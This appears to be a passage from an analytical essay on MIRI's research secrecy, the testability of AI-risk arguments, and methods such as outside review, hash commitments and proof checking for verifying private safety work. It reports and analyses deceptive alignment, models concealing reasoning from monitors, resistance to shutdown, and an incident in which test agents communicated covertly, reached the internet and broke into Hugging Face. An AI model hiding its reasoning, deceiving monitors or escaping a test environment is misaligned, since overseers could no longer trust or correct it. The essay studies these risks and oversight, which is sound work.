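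Suppose a reader gives the theory a 50 per cent chance. Troubling incidents would appear by now with 90 per cent probability if it is true, and with 60 per cent probability if it is false. After seeing incidents, the reader should raise the estimate to

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.45 / 0.75 = 60%.

Had there been no incidents, the estimate should have fallen to

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.05 / 0.25 = 20%.

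With these invented numbers, the incidents are modest evidence, and their absence would have been strong evidence in the opposite direction. Barnett and colleagues in effect dispute the 60 per cent. If AIs with ordinary human drives would misbehave just as often, the incidents should not change the estimate.

The same page of the supplement also describes behavior that is harder to call human. Conversations among several language models drift into gibberish, and GPT-5 writes poor prose that other models call delightful. These examples suggest that the systems have unusual minds, but they fall far short of showing a willingness to kill.

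### Replies to the charge

One reply is that people can sometimes predict an outcome without predicting the path to it. A beginner who plays a strong chess program can't predict its moves but can be confident of losing. However, that confidence rests on thousands of earlier games, and there is no comparable record for superintelligence. A theory about an outcome usually also implies something about what happens beforehand. An engineer who expects a bridge to collapse may not know when, but should expect its cracks to widen and should reconsider if they don't.

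Another reply, the Effective Altruism Forum post *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks*, goes through the Mechanize essay and agrees that predictions need a theory with evidence behind it, but denies that this criticism settles the matter. People give very different arguments for catastrophe, but the author does not lower the estimated risk much on that account, since the field has yet to settle on a shared framework. The disagreement does make the author wary of assigning high probabilities to doom. This seems right, because an argument that nobody can test may still justify precautions against a moderate risk but is a poor basis for near-certainty.

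Yudkowsky and Soares rely most on the difference between weak and powerful systems. Developers have a chance to fix a weak AI that misbehaves, but they would have no chance to fix one that could defeat humanity, so methods that work on the weak AI may fail on the powerful one. A commenter quoted in *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* accepted the difference but thought the two situations might still be similar in the ways that matter, just as a machine built in America usually works in Australia. Barnett and colleagues add that AI will probably pass through many intermediate levels of power. They compare AIs at these levels to Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but can't take over the world.

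The intermediate levels make part of the dispute testable. If the methods that control one generation of AI keep working on the next, which is more powerful and has more freedom to act, that is evidence that they generalise. New kinds of failure in each generation would be evidence against this. Neither result would prove what happens at the last step, but either should change people's confidence about it.

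Barnett and colleagues need to meet the same standard. They think developers can make AI safe by deploying it, observing problems and correcting them, and they cite the improvement in controllability from GPT-1 to GPT-5. But when problems appear, they can answer that the behaviour is rare, human or fixable. Unless they say how frequent or severe a problem would have to be to change their minds, their optimism is also compatible with almost any outcome short of a catastrophe.

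### When passing a test looks like evidence of deception

A sufficiently capable AI might recognise a safety test and behave well until it was over. Navaie therefore warns that an apparent pass "may itself be evidence of deceptive alignment", in which the AI only pretends to share its developers' goals. Taken carelessly, this warning makes the claim that an AI is dangerous unfalsifiable, because either passing or failing the test would count as evidence of misalignment.

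Suppose an AI has a 60 per cent chance of being safe, a 20 per cent chance of being openly misaligned and a 20 per cent chance of being deceptive. Safe and deceptive AIs always pass the test, and openly misaligned ones always fail. After a pass, the chance that the AI is safe is 0.6 / 0.8, or 75 per cent, and the chance that it is deceptive is 25 per cent. Navaie is right that deception has become more likely, but the total chance of misalignment has fallen from 40 to 25 per cent. A pass can be weak evidence of safety, but it is evidence of danger overall only if dangerous AIs are more likely to pass than safe ones.

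In *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, Yudkowsky and Soares respond to an experiment that seems to favour optimism by distinguishing the "mask" an AI wears from the machinery that picks the mask. If that is their objection, good behaviour in conversation will never do much to persuade them, but research into the machinery could.

The table below lists some observations that could count for or against Yudkowsky and Soares's argument before any catastrophe. It omits the fictional takeover in the book's second part because they state in *Resources for Part II* that it "isn’t a prediction".

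| Observation | Effect on the argument | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot claims to be friendly | Almost none | Its developers trained it to make the claim |
| Serious misbehaviour becomes rarer as systems gain ability and freedom | Weakens it | Systems may behave well only when they suspect a test |
| Each new generation defeats the safety methods that worked on the last | Strengthens it | Developers may find new methods in time |
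| Systems resist shutdown in realistic work, without prompting | Strengthens it | A system may have misunderstood its instructions |
| Researchers can read a system's goals from its internal workings, and the goals match those its developers intended | Weakens it substantially | The tools may miss part of what drives the system |

Both sides could agree in advance how much each observation should matter. Otherwise, each can keep explaining away the results it dislikes. The argument is partly falsifiable because its claims about how training shapes an AI's drives have consequences that people can observe now, though its claim about the final step has no such consequences.

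### How privacy could add to the suspicion

Nondisclosure could still make MIRI's public argument look less testable than it is. Suppose a researcher's belief that alignment is extremely hard rests partly on unpublished work. Critics can answer only the published reasons. If they succeed, the researcher may remain just as confident because of the unpublished ones, and the critics will reasonably suspect that no answer would change the researcher's mind.

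The failure of MIRI's private project may have contributed to this problem. When a capable team searches for new foundations and fails, that could be useful evidence that alignment is hard. But because MIRI never explained the failure, critics can just as easily attribute it to bad management or a bad idea.

An appeal to private reasoning can also sound like evasion, whatever the speaker intends. When Soares refused to explain a remark about AGI, Taylor took this to mean that he knew of a workable design, which Soares denied. Someone more sceptical might have thought he had nothing to explain.

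MIRI also stopped publishing forecasts of its research progress because it kept its research private. Those forecasts were not about how AI would behave, so they would not have answered Barnett and colleagues, but they would have shown outsiders how well MIRI's researchers predicted things they knew about. If MIRI made private forecasts about AI that came true, it cannot use them as public evidence, since outsiders cannot confirm that it made them or count the ones that failed.

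Privacy could have caused distrust in these ways, but that doesn't show that it did. The Mechanize essay is some evidence against a large effect. Barnett and colleagues criticise parables, imprecise concepts and a lack of experiments, but they never mention nondisclosure. Nearly all their objections would remain if MIRI released all its notebooks.

### What studies of the field have found

The best-known study of the field's culture is *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, which Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues published in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024. They argue that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and longtermism (the view that improving the far future is a moral priority) have merged into one "epistemic community" with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. Their evidence is qualitative and comes from online forums, career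 advising, AI forecasting, research papers and prize competitions.

Outsiders can largely observe all of these activities, so Ahmed and colleagues were mainly describing a community that persuades and recruits in public. In their view, outsiders need to understand how the community's moral convictions and claims to knowledge support each other before they can evaluate those claims. A group could publish everything it wrote and still face this criticism. The study describes a culture but does not measure how much AI researchers distrust it, or why.

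Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailed a survey to 1,090 people, mostly authors of NeurIPS papers, and received 111 responses. About 66 per cent of the respondents were academics, 16 per cent worked in industry and 9 per cent were safety researchers. About 77 per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43 per cent also agreed that people generally overstate those risks. Many respondents therefore take the subject seriously without accepting anything like MIRI's conclusion.

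Field also asked how well respondents knew certain ideas from AI safety. Sixty-three per cent had never heard of, or knew only the name of, "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. The figure was 77 per cent for "coherent extrapolated volition", a proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed. Yudkowsky published that proposal in 2004, so its obscurity can't be due to a policy that MIRI adopted 14 years later.

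Respondents who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to think that people overstate the risks, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in that opinion. It may not cause even that much, since people already worried about the risks have more reason to read about the subject. Field also randomly assigned participants one of four short readings and found no clear change in their views. Only 87 people reached the questions that followed, or about 22 per reading, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect.

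The survey's results make unfamiliarity a plausible reason for some scepticism, but they can't show whether secrecy added to it, because the survey included no questions about MIRI or nondisclosure.

### Other reasons for distrust

MIRI's manner had put people off before it moved its exploratory research out of public view in 2017. In its 2016 grant review, Open Philanthropy wrote that MIRI often communicated in "idiosyncratic and undiplomatic ways". It believed that MIRI's way of discussing alignment had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the problem, or reluctant to work on it for fear of being associated with MIRI. It also cited unprofessional behaviour by staff. This was the judgement of a sympathetic funder, not a survey of researchers.

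The same style appeared in a post from April Fool's Day 2022, in which a MIRI co-founder announced that the institute's new strategy was "death with dignity". Kraus (2025) opens *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of the book, with that post. A reader who disliked the post was reacting to something MIRI had chosen to make public.

Academics also found the usual signs of reliable work missing. *How effective and efficient is the funding policy of Open Philanthropy*, which a philosopher of science wrote, apparently in early 2018, reports no journal article among MIRI's publications since 2015. It also says that *Logical Induction* had not appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. That paper was available online, but this did not show that experts had approved it.

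Much of the field publishes in places that academics don't read or don't respect. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes researchers who post their findings first, or only, on LessWrong. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics had considered alignment "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared their suspicion to what people feel towards someone "trying to recruit you to their religion", and neither she nor Krueger attributed the attitude to secrecy.

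In 2023 Krueger listed the reasons that safety researchers outside universities usually gave him for not publishing in academic venues: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they didn't know how to write machine-learning papers, or they were too busy. Fear of speeding up AI was not on his list. The list is one professor's summary and isn't about MIRI in particular, but it suggests that much of the field's separation from academia comes from convenience.

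A private vocabulary can keep out critics just as unpublished research can. *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* cites the economist Robin Hanson, who observed that small groups with surprising beliefs develop their own language, which sceptics don't bother to learn. The sceptics then attack the conclusion in general terms, and the insiders complain that nobody has answered their arguments. Each side can come to think the other immune to evidence, even when all the arguments are public. Unfamiliarity doesn't explain all the disagreement, though, because the post puts the chance of doom at only about 5 per cent and its author had learned the language.

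Funding gives outsiders another reason to doubt the field's independence. Transformer reports that Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy now calls itself, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the arrival of transformative AI. Many researchers, grantmakers and company staff also share friends, offices and homes. Transformer's sources thought people generally handled these ties in good faith, but an outsider may see several organisations agreeing and wonder whether one funder's views explain it. (Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder.)

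Critics sometimes overstate how uniform the field is. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) summarises complaints that the field's ties to effective altruism, longtermism and rationalism make it ideologically uniform and exclude other voices. But the interviewer who spoke to 17 safety experts for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) met more opposition to the standard views than expected, and thought the field was more divided than an outsider might think. Seventeen interviews are too few to establish how common each view is, but they suggest that outsiders can't see some of the disagreements within the field, even when no rule forbids discussing them.

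Secrecy at AI companies may matter more than MIRI's. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff reviewed papers for unflattering implications. Another former researcher there said that claims about AI's benefits faced a much lower bar than claims about its downsides. Selective publication can mislead readers more than silence, because the papers that appear give a biased picture. An academic who distrusts "closed" safety research may be thinking of these companies rather than MIRI.

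The timing favours the older causes, since MIRI's style, unfamiliar vocabulary and distance from academic publishing all predate 2018 and sceptics still mention them. Nondisclosure probably made things harder for people who were already trying to evaluate MIRI, such as Larks, who stopped donating mainly because of it. But Larks complained that the research was closed, not that MIRI's claims were unfalsifiable.

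No study appears to isolate the effect of nondisclosure on how AI researchers see MIRI or its arguments. Researchers could test this by giving every participant the same summary of the argument about superintelligence, telling a random half about the nondisclosure policy, and asking everyone whether any evidence could count against the argument. To have a good chance of detecting a rise from 40 to 50 per cent in the share who answer no, they would need nearly 400 people in each group. At the response rate Field achieved, that would mean emailing about 8,000 AI researchers.

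## How private research can still be checked

A group that has good reason to withhold a result can still give outsiders something to check by releasing part of the result or showing all of it to a few people. One method can show that a theorem is true, while another shows only that a document existed by a certain date. MIRI published spending totals and short progress reports while its private programme ran, but there is no public sign that it used any of the stronger methods on that work.

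### Letting an outsider read everything

The most direct method is to give a trusted outsider the full work and let that person report on it publicly. Anthropic did this in 2025 with a study of sabotage risk, the risk that its AI models would act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) concluded that the risk from the models Anthropic had deployed by that summer was very low, though not quite negligible. Anthropic removed some passages before publishing the report and released it with two reviews, one by its own staff and one by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

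METR received the complete and redacted drafts on 20 August and published its verdict ten weeks later. According to its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR also read the internal review, sample data from alignment tests, and the evidence behind an earlier decision about how autonomous the model was. It sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions its verdict would depend on, including that nobody had trained the model to conceal a dangerous ability. It then asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, so that it could compare their accounts with the company's.

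Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because a model that loses reward for writing down a bad motive may keep the motive and learn to stop writing it down. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. An earlier version of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the final version listed 3 significant and 9 minor ones. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but thought the company was too confident that its tests would reveal a model that pursued a bad aim without reasoning about it in writing.

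Anthropic also asked METR to judge the redactions. These covered how Anthropic filters training data, how it trains its models, how the models differ between generations, and the status of its internal research. METR found the redactions "justified on balance" and confirmed that the public version marked each one, so readers know nothing else was removed. The only redactions METR considered important to its own assessment were the details Anthropic had used to rule out a dramatic jump in ability between models. These included estimates of how much more computation had gone into the newer model, which METR could not verify directly and had to take on trust.

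METR had access, competence and time, which are most of what scrutiny requires, and Anthropic responded to its objections. But METR had managed to interview only one employee by the time it published, and it could not publish Anthropic's answers to the checklist. Under a nondisclosure agreement, Anthropic could also read the review before publication, though it made no changes.

A favourable review of this kind shows that a competent reader found the argument sound, given what the company provided. A dishonest company could leave out a damaging document, and reviewers can't ask for a document they don't know about. The reviewers did not think their process would withstand a developer determined to game it. A reviewer who hopes to be given access again also has a reason to be lenient.

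METR (2026) has since repeated the exercise with an unredacted copy of Anthropic's sabotage report on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on five passages missing from the public version and on answers to more than two dozen questions.

METR tried to cover several companies at once in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The companies gave up the power to approve the report, which they had held under some earlier arrangements, but any company could leave silently before clearing its private information for publication. Companies could also remove private information, and METR mentioned this only when it considered the omission highly relevant to its conclusions. METR acknowledged that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability. If six companies joined such a project and the two with the worst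 evidence left, readers would see four fairly reassuring accounts without knowing that two companies had left. Announcing the participants at the start would reveal such departures.

MIRI could have used the same method on its private programme, much as it had shown logical induction to Christiano and Dewey in confidence in 2016.

### A board that must reconsider

A review board decides whether to release a result, which is a different question from the one METR answers. MIRI left that decision to its own researchers and set no date for revisiting it. Under a stricter arrangement, a researcher would submit a finding to a small board that includes people from outside the group. The members would vote, and if they withheld the finding, they would record their reason and a date for another vote, perhaps 18 months later.

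If nobody acts on that date and the finding stays private, the date is only a reminder. Publishing the finding by default would force somebody to make the case again for keeping it secret, so a busy organisation couldn't keep a harmless result private through neglect. But this rule could also release a dangerous result that nobody remembered to review, so a cautious group might automatically publish only findings that the board had rated as low risk.

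The voting rule matters too. Suppose a board has five members, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of misjudging a result:

| Votes needed to release | Chance of withholding a harmless result | Chance of releasing a dangerous result |
|---|---|---|
| Five of five | 41% | 1 in 100,000 |
| Four of five | 8% | About 1 in 2,000 |
| Three of five | 0.9% | 0.9% |

Dropping the single veto removes most of the unnecessary secrecy, and requiring four votes still makes a dangerous release very unlikely. But if members trained together or work for the same funder, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and the real chances will be worse than these.

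A board shows outsiders that someone other than the author considered whether to publish. Its decision to withhold research does not show that the research is good, since a board can also withhold a worthless idea. A group can game the process by choosing members who already agree with it, renewing every restriction without discussion, or not submitting awkward results. Publishing yearly counts of the findings considered and released would help expose this. If a board considered 40 findings and released none, donors would have reason to ask why, even without reading them.

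### Committing to a document without showing it

Scientists have long wanted to prove that they had an idea first without giving it away. In 1676 Robert Hooke published his law of springs as an anagram of its Latin statement and revealed the solution two years later. Anagrams are unreliable because the same letters can spell several things. Kepler rearranged Galileo's anagram about Saturn into a sentence about the moons of Mars.

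A cryptographic commitment does the same job much better. It uses a hash function, a procedure that turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. The widely used function SHA-256 turns the letters "abc" into 64 characters beginning "ba7816bf", and changing even one letter gives a completely different string. To commit to a research paper, a group takes these steps:

1. It saves the paper as a file and generates a random string of 256 bits.
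2. It puts the random string in front of the file and computes the hash of the two together.
3. It publishes the hash somewhere with a reliable date, such as a newspaper, and keeps the paper and the random string private.
4. Later it publishes both, and anyone can recompute the hash and compare it with the one in the newspaper.

The random string keeps outsiders from guessing what the file says. Without it, someone who suspected that the file contained one of 10,000 possible sentences could hash them all in a moment and see which one matched. The hash also keeps the group from swapping in a different paper later. To prepare two papers with the same hash and reveal whichever suited it, the group would have to compute about 2¹²⁸ hashes if the function has no weakness, which would take around ten trillion years at a billion billion hashes a second. Someone might still discover a weakness during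 a long delay, so a careful group would commit with two unrelated functions.

Until the group opens the commitment, outsiders know only that some file exists, not what it contains. Opening it proves that the group had exactly this file by the date in the newspaper, but not that the contents are true or that the group wrote them.

The easiest way to cheat is to reveal only the commitments that turned out to be right. Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible sets of answers. A group could commit to each set separately, wait for events, and open only the correct one. Without knowing anything, it would appear to have made ten correct predictions. To prevent this, a group can number its commitments in a public list and promise to open them all by a fixed date, and readers can count any left unopened as failures. If some are too dangerous to open, a trusted outsider can read them and report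 how many were correct.

MIRI could have used a numbered list like this for any private forecasts it made, so that outsiders could later check the failures as well as the successes. If MIRI had published a hash of Soares's tiling solution in 2018, it could now show exactly what he had then, but a mathematician would still have to check the argument for gaps.

### Checking a private proof by machine

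Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians can write definitions, theorems and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check every step. A group with a secret proof can write it in Lean and give the files to a third party, who runs the checker on a computer the group doesn't control. The third party should also check that the proof contains no "sorry", the placeholder Lean accepts for an unfinished step, and list the axioms it uses, because anyone can prove anything after adding a false one. The group can then publish the theorem and the third party's confirmation while keeping the proof private.

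The result is stronger than an expert's opinion. The reviewer who found an error in MIRI's 2016 proof about unbounded delays noticed that one step used a formula outside the conditions in which it holds, and Lean would have rejected that step. In principle, a group could even do without the third party by using zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique for convincing anyone that it has a valid proof without revealing any of it.

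But a checker can't show whether a theorem matters for safety. Suppose a group proves that every AI system meeting conditions A and B will obey its operators. If A and B contradict each other, no system can meet both, so the theorem is true but useless. A group could also define "obey" so weakly that even a switched-off computer would meet the definition. Someone who understands the subject has to read the definitions, and Open Philanthropy's reviewers and Soares would then disagree again about whether the result was worth having. Even publishing the theorem without its proof can reveal something, since other researchers try harder once they know a proof exists.

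AI companies now give the public some results that can be checked without seeing how they were produced. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Other mathematicians can verify that proof line by line, but they will learn nothing from it about whether the model is safe.

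A proof checker cannot test most private safety research, because most of it does not consist of theorems. MIRI's later programme, for example, consisted largely of software experiments and attempts to form clearer concepts.

### Lists of projects and accounts of failure

The easiest disclosure is a list of projects without technical details. A group might report that two people spent about 9,000 hours on a theoretical project, that it gave the project a 20 per cent chance of success at the start, and that it abandoned the work after two and a half years. It could also give its reason for not publishing, such as danger or lack of time. The commenter who questioned MIRI during its 2025 fundraiser wanted a list much like this.

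Donors can use a list to judge a group's record, though not to tell whether any single result is sound. Suppose a group starts 20 independent projects and gives each a 20 per cent chance of success. It should expect about four to succeed. If none does, the forecasts were probably too optimistic, because if they were accurate, all 20 projects would fail only about 1 per cent of the time. Donors could therefore check a group's claim to be well calibrated.

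Groups can cheat by deciding afterwards what counted as success, by splitting one success into three, or by leaving out projects they abandoned early. They can rule out most of this by publishing a commitment to the list when each project starts. Donors also need to know how hard a group looked for bad news. When Anthropic reported that it had found no concerning incidents of certain kinds, METR advised it to put more effort into collecting and documenting incidents, so that a report of none would be more convincing. METR also recommended that Anthropic make more predictions about its models in advance.

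A group can publish an account of its failed work that explains what it tried, what it expected, and where it got stuck. This takes more effort than a list but is more useful to other researchers. Abandoned ideas are usually the least dangerous to release, but a failed design may contain a part that works, so the group could first show the account to an outside reader. MIRI's private programme is an obvious subject for such an account. Even two pages on whether the software, the problem or the theory caused the most trouble would help another team decide whether to try again.

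### Secrecy for safety and secrecy for profit

All these methods work more easily for a nonprofit like MIRI, which had little to sell, than for a company, because a company usually also has a commercial reason to keep its research private. A training method that would help a rival is a commercial asset as well as a possible danger.

Google DeepMind is the best-documented case. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the laboratory had made it harder for its researchers to publish. Seven current and former DeepMind scientists told the newspaper about the restrictions, which they said were meant to protect the company's lead, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The new rules included a six-month embargo on "strategic" generative AI papers, and researchers often had to persuade several members of staff that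 a paper was worth publishing. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes one researcher who could not imagine DeepMind now releasing the papers on the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

DeepMind also reportedly held back work that showed Google's models performing worse, and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* relays both claims. It is hard to see how hiding a poor score protects the public. Withholding a paper on weaknesses in a rival's model is more ambiguous, because publishing it might help attackers and might also start a quarrel between the two companies. People outside DeepMind would see no paper in either case.

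DeepMind may have lost some researchers because of the restrictions, one of the drawbacks Soares predicted for MIRI. Fortune (2026) reported that DeepMind began losing more staff to rivals at about the time it tightened the rules. But a quarter of those who had left in the previous year went to Anthropic, which also keeps training methods and models private, so the publication rules can't fully explain the departures.

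Anthropic gave two reasons for redacting its sabotage report: preventing misuse and protecting commercially sensitive information. METR agreed that these reasons covered the redacted passages, but did not say which reason applied to which passage. When METR explained what harm disclosure might do, it mentioned the benefit to competitors. This suggests that commercial sensitivity was a major reason for the redactions, but readers can't be sure without seeing the passages.

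Safety and profit motives for secrecy are hard to tell apart, even in principle. According to the spillover argument, a safety researcher should withhold any insight that would help others build powerful AI sooner, and a company that wants to stay ahead should withhold the same insight. Its staff could sincerely give either reason. The company's behaviour is more informative when the motives conflict. A company moved by safety would warn rival safety teams about a danger it had found and publish embarrassing results that help others avoid harm, while one moved by profit would do neither and would release a risky product if it sold well.

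After OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2, companies mostly shipped their models with safeguards, as The Decoder recounts. In April 2026, however, Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking ability, as reported in Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). Giving up sales by withholding a whole product is some evidence of a safety motive, but news that a model is too dangerous to release also advertises how capable it is. By September, both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) described them as trying to convince investors that they were growing fast while assuring governments that their models were safe. A cautious announcement could help them do both.

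An outside reviewer could read each withheld passage and publish how many the company removed for safety, how many for profit and how many for both. The public would then know how far to defer to the company's decisions to withhold material.

### Unreleased models

Companies now also keep some AI systems private. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its staff were heavily using an unreleased "Model 2" for coding, autonomous tasks, and generating data. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the model appeared to be more powerful than Mythos, and the company had no plans to release it. Anthropic called it one of many exploratory versions that it trains without intending to sell. It also admitted it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier assessments, because its most concrete tests could no longer register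 improvements.

By November the difference had grown. Mills reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed these could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and some feared executives would choose profit over safety. Mills spoke to more than two dozen anonymous sources familiar with the debates. Worried people have more reason to talk to a journalist, so the report shows that serious doubts exist inside both companies but not how many employees share them. Anthropic responded that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

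An incident in July supports Anthropic on that point, because a model the public could not use harmed an outside company. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of a group of AI agents, most of them copies of an unreleased research model, and had switched off some of their safeguards for the test. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) describes how the agents found an unintended way to communicate, gained access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

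These developments also make outside review harder. METR accepted Anthropic's 2025 conclusion partly because Claude Opus 4 was bad at complex tasks and could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them. Mills's sources said the strongest internal models sometimes conceal their reasoning or write a misleading version for the people who monitor them. If so, reviewers need access to the model as well as the company's documents.

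### The case against building AGI in secret

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, warned about this situation in April 2025 in AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He guessed that companies usually announced a new capability three to nine months after first having it. He expected the delay to grow as companies approached AGI, because their leaders would fear a public backlash, faster competition and government interference. He also expected AI to be doing much of the research by then, so fewer people would need to know.

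As a result, he argued, a few dozen people would have to find out whether the most powerful AI in the world was trustworthy, and a similarly small group of company leaders and government officials would decide which of their warnings to take seriously. Some alignment failures would lead a system to hide them. A small team in a hurry would probably miss one, so he thought the most likely outcome was a misaligned system that its makers believed to be safe. If the team did succeed in aligning it, a handful of people would control a system that could help them seize power. His worry resembles Millidge's doubt about small trusted circles, but with far more at stake.

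Kokotajlo once favoured secrecy because he thought openness would start a race that the least careful developer would win. He changed his mind because he came to believe that rivals were already racing about as hard as they could, and that foreign governments would learn the secrets anyway. He pointed out that the Manhattan Project hid the atomic bomb from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

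Kokotajlo proposed a compromise in which companies would keep their models' weights secret but tell the public what their best internal systems could do. They would publish their argument for believing those systems safe and let employees criticise it without permission. They would also give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model still in use inside the company. Kokotajlo thought this would increase the brainpower examining the systems 10 to 1,000 times. He said he was not confident about any of the specific proposals.

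The comparison with the Soviet Union is weaker for rivals within one country. An American startup can't spy on OpenAI as a foreign intelligence service might, so it could gain more from disclosure. Ten thousand people is also a lot to trust with a powerful hacking tool, even if the company records what they do. But most of what Kokotajlo asked companies to reveal concerns how a system behaves, and people can study that without learning how to build the system. MIRI's theories couldn't be separated in this way, because explaining an idea reveals most of it.

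Companies have adopted a small part of this. Anthropic disclosed that Model 2 existed and summarised its risks, so the model was not secret in the sense Kokotajlo feared. But outside researchers could not use the model to check Anthropic's claims.

### What the law requires

Three American states have passed laws that require some disclosure. The laws apply to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, but their main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

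| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company must publish a safety framework | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | From January 2028 |
| Company must publish a report when it releases a new model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Company must send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Company must hire an independent auditor | No | No | Every year from 2028 |

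A safety framework is a document explaining how a company assesses and manages catastrophic risks, including those from models it uses only internally. New York's requirements for frameworks and release reports are identical to California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

The release reports do not cover internal models. *California SB 53* (2025) requires one when a company "deploys" a model, which means making it available to a third party other than an outside evaluator. A company could use a model like Model 2 internally for years without publishing such a report. It would have to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, but these summaries are exempt from public-records requests. New York's office will receive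 similar summaries, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Narayan proposes that states share these confidential reports through a platform financial regulators already use, which would inform more officials but not the public.

California lets companies redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security or public safety from what they publish. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. A company therefore has to say which of these reasons it is relying on, but nobody independent has to check the claim. California also prohibits companies from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

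Of the three, only Illinois requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must have expertise in the safety of frontier models and no financial interest in the company, and the company may not make payment depend on the result. The company must show the auditor everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what it has published, though it can forbid the auditor to take notes or remove documents. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the company must publish a redacted copy. The rules for independence would also suit a voluntary review board.

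The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law, which includes following its own framework. That is a narrower task than METR's, which was to assess whether the company's argument was right. A company with a vague framework could pass every audit while its models became more dangerous.

None of the three laws requires anyone to publish research. They don't apply to MIRI, since it trains no models of that size. At a large company, they could lead to an outsider seeing unpublished work, for example if an Illinois auditor had to read an internal study to judge whether the company had followed its framework. But suppose a company discovers that a common training method teaches models to hide their reasoning, and has seen this only in a model it uses internally. At most, a few state officials would receive a summary of the resulting risk, which they must keep confidential, and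 other companies could go on using the method without knowing about the problem.
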